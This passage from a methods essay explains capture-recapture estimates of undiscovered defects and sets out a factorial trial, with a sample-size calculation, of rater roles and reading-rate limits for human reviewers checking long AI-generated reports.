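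Other versions of the method allow defects to differ in difficulty, raters to differ in ability, or both. Briand and colleagues tested them on the lists from NASA's developers, using only the sessions in which people read with their normal method. They grouped the readers' lists to form teams of two to six and compared the estimates with the known number of defects. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four readers, no version was both accurate on average and free of extreme errors. For larger teams, they recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows defects to differ in difficulty.

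*Evaluation of capture-recapture models* later tested the method on defects that students had made naturally in requirements documents. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect the document again.

That decision requires less accuracy than a count of the remaining defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a team that has found 20 of a document's 30 defects, at a company that requires inspections to find at least 57%. An estimate 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the detection rate at 83% instead of 67%, but the document passes either way. In the paper's simulations of two-person inspections, using Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But the formula isn't reliable enough for a client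 who needs to know whether a clinical summary still contains five defects or none.

The method is better suited to large groups. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies it to bug reports from crowds of software testers, using successive samples of reports in place of inspectors.

### Different roles and a misleading overlap

Assigning roles can reduce the overlap without any change in the report. If the raters who found 20 and 15 defects shared only two, the formula would give

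20 × 15 / 2 = 150

The faulty assumption is that the raters search independently, so that the second rater is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the first rater found it. Suppose a report has 25 defects in its sources and 25 in its figures.

| Rater | Source defects found | Figure defects found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tracer | 18 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 20 |
| Recalculator | 2 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 15 |

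If chance determines which defects the raters find within each class, their lists share about 2.5 defects on average. The formula then gives an estimate of about 120 to 150 defects for a report that has 50. The raters have found about two thirds of the defects, but the estimate implies less than a third.

Even the most flexible of the standard models doesn't solve this problem. It calculates the chance that rater *i* finds defect *j* as

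pᵢⱼ = pᵢ × pⱼ

where the first factor is the rater's ability and the second is how easy the defect is to find. A rater who is nine times as good as a colleague at finding source defects must then also be nine times as good with figures. Briand and colleagues point out that the model therefore doesn't cover perspective-based reading. They mention an estimator that Ebrahimi proposed in 1997 for inspectors who specialise or work together, but did not test it because NASA's developers had done neither in the sessions they used.

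Another approach is to group similar defects and estimate each group separately. In simulations by Vander Wiel and Votta, which Briand and colleagues summarise, grouping defects that were about equally easy to find improved the estimates. In the example with two raters, applying the formula to each group gives 25 source defects and 25 figure defects on average. But each estimate depends on about one shared defect, and if the lists share none in a group, the formula divides by zero.

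A more dependable method is to have at least two raters in every role and compare only those with the same role. If two source tracers each find five defects, and four of those are the same, the formula estimates a total of 5 × 5 / 4, or about six, and the tracers have already found six between them. This estimate covers only defects that source tracing can expose. The evaluator can't simply add up the estimates for different roles, because some defects would be counted twice.

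The formula fails more badly the more the roles differ. At Lund, readers with different perspectives mostly found the same defects, so roles like those would distort the estimate much less. Low overlap can mean that the roles work well, that the report has many undiscovered defects, or that the raters were careless. Planting defects can show which explanation is right, so it is the better method for a trial of roles.

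### A trial of roles and reading rates

The missing experiment would compare raters assigned different roles with raters given identical instructions on the same long AI outputs, with and without a limit on reading rate. In half the teams, all three raters would look for any defects. In the other half, one rater would trace sources, one would recalculate figures and one would make the decision the report is meant to support.

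Suppose each report has 40 pages and ten planted defects, and each rater has five hours. With the pace limit, software releases ten pages at the start of each of the first four hours, which leaves the fifth for finishing tasks. Without it, raters receive all 40 pages at once and divide the time as they like. Both groups spend the same time, so any difference between them comes from the pace. Raters with roles must also fit their tasks into the five hours, so the source tracer can check perhaps six claims instead of ten.

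This is a factorial trial, meaning it varies two things at once and tests every combination. Every team contributes to both comparisons, so the experimenter doesn't need separate raters to test the reading rate. Finding out whether the limit helps raters with roles more than it helps other raters would take far more data. The trial would also need teams whose members all share a role, for the same reason as the trial of perspectives.

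### How many defects the trial needs

Power analyses were exceedingly rare in the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed, but the calculation for this trial is short. The NASA experiment provides a plausible difference, since perspective teams found 62% of the defects and the others 48%. The number of defects needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 0.62 and 0.48, this gives

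7.84 × (0.2356 + 0.2496) / 0.0196 = 194

This assumes that finding one defect is independent of finding another, which is unrealistic for defects in the same report. A tired team may miss most of them, and a clearly written report may make them all easier to find. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if a team always finds either all the defects in a report or none. The experimenter multiplies the sample size by

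1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of planted defects per report and ρ is the correlation. With ten defects and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 370 defects. That takes 37 readings, where a reading is one team working through one report.

| Planted defects per report | Defects needed per group | Readings needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 272 | 55 |
| 10 | 369 | 37 |
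| 20 | 563 | 29 |
| 30 | 757 | 26 |

Planting 30 defects instead of ten triples the planting work but saves only 11 readings per group. It also makes the report less realistic. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. If it is 0.2, each group needs about 540 defects at ten per report. If the true difference is only seven points, such as 55% against 48%, each group needs about 1,500 defects even with a correlation of 0.1. The true difference could easily be that small, because practice may have inflated the NASA difference.

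The analysis also has to account for the similarity among errors in the same paper, so *Auditing AI peer reviewers* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single errors. For one type of error in its astrophysics papers, the best system found 82.2% and the next best found 72.7%, but the difference was not significant.

### Balancing the order

Everybody in the NASA experiment used the normal method first, so practice may explain part of the gain. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping each team in the same role condition throughout.

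Reading rates are easier to switch, so each team can read one report with the limit and another without it. In the table, A and B are a pair of reports, and "limited" means ten pages an hour.

| First session | Second session |
|---|---|
| A, limited | B, unlimited |
| A, unlimited | B, limited |
| B, limited | A, unlimited |
| B, unlimited | A, limited |

Each report and each reading rate comes first equally often, so neither practice nor an easier report favours one side. With five such pairs of reports, each of the two role conditions needs 20 teams, one for every row and pair. That makes 40 readings per condition, a little more than the calculation requires. A team may do similarly well on both its reports, so the experimenter should recruit more teams if possible. The sessions should also take place at the same time of day, since fatigue may have affected the NASA results.

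The 80 readings would take 1,200 hours of rater time, plus the work of planting defects and checking findings. That is less than the roughly 2,000 hours needed to score a single model on GDPval.

### Comparing hours and severity

The fairest comparison is the number of defects each group finds in the same total hours, because raters using almost any method find more defects if they spend longer. Suppose teams with roles find 62% of the defects in 18 hours and teams without roles find 48% in 14. Both groups find about 3.4% per hour, so the higher total may come entirely from the extra time. Ranking methods by defects found per hour would favour skimming, because raters find the obvious defects first. A team that finds 20% in three hours would have the best hourly rate but miss most of the defects.

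Those hours should include training and the time needed to check the findings. If teams with roles flag 12 more items per report and each item takes five minutes to check, checking them adds an hour per report that doesn't appear in the raters' records.

The experimenter also has to report serious and minor defects separately. Suppose three of the ten planted defects could change the client's decision.

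| Team | Serious defects found | Minor defects found | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical instructions | 1 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 70% |
| Different roles | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 60% |

The team with the lower overall rate is more useful to the client. Specialists should rate the severity of each planted defect before the trial, so that the results can't influence their ratings. They should rate defects by the harm they could do rather than by how easy they are to notice, since a single misplaced decimal point can cause a tenfold overdose. With three serious defects per report, the trial would have only 120 of them in each role condition, too few to reliably detect a difference of 14 points. An experimenter who cares mainly about serious defects should base the sample size on those alone.
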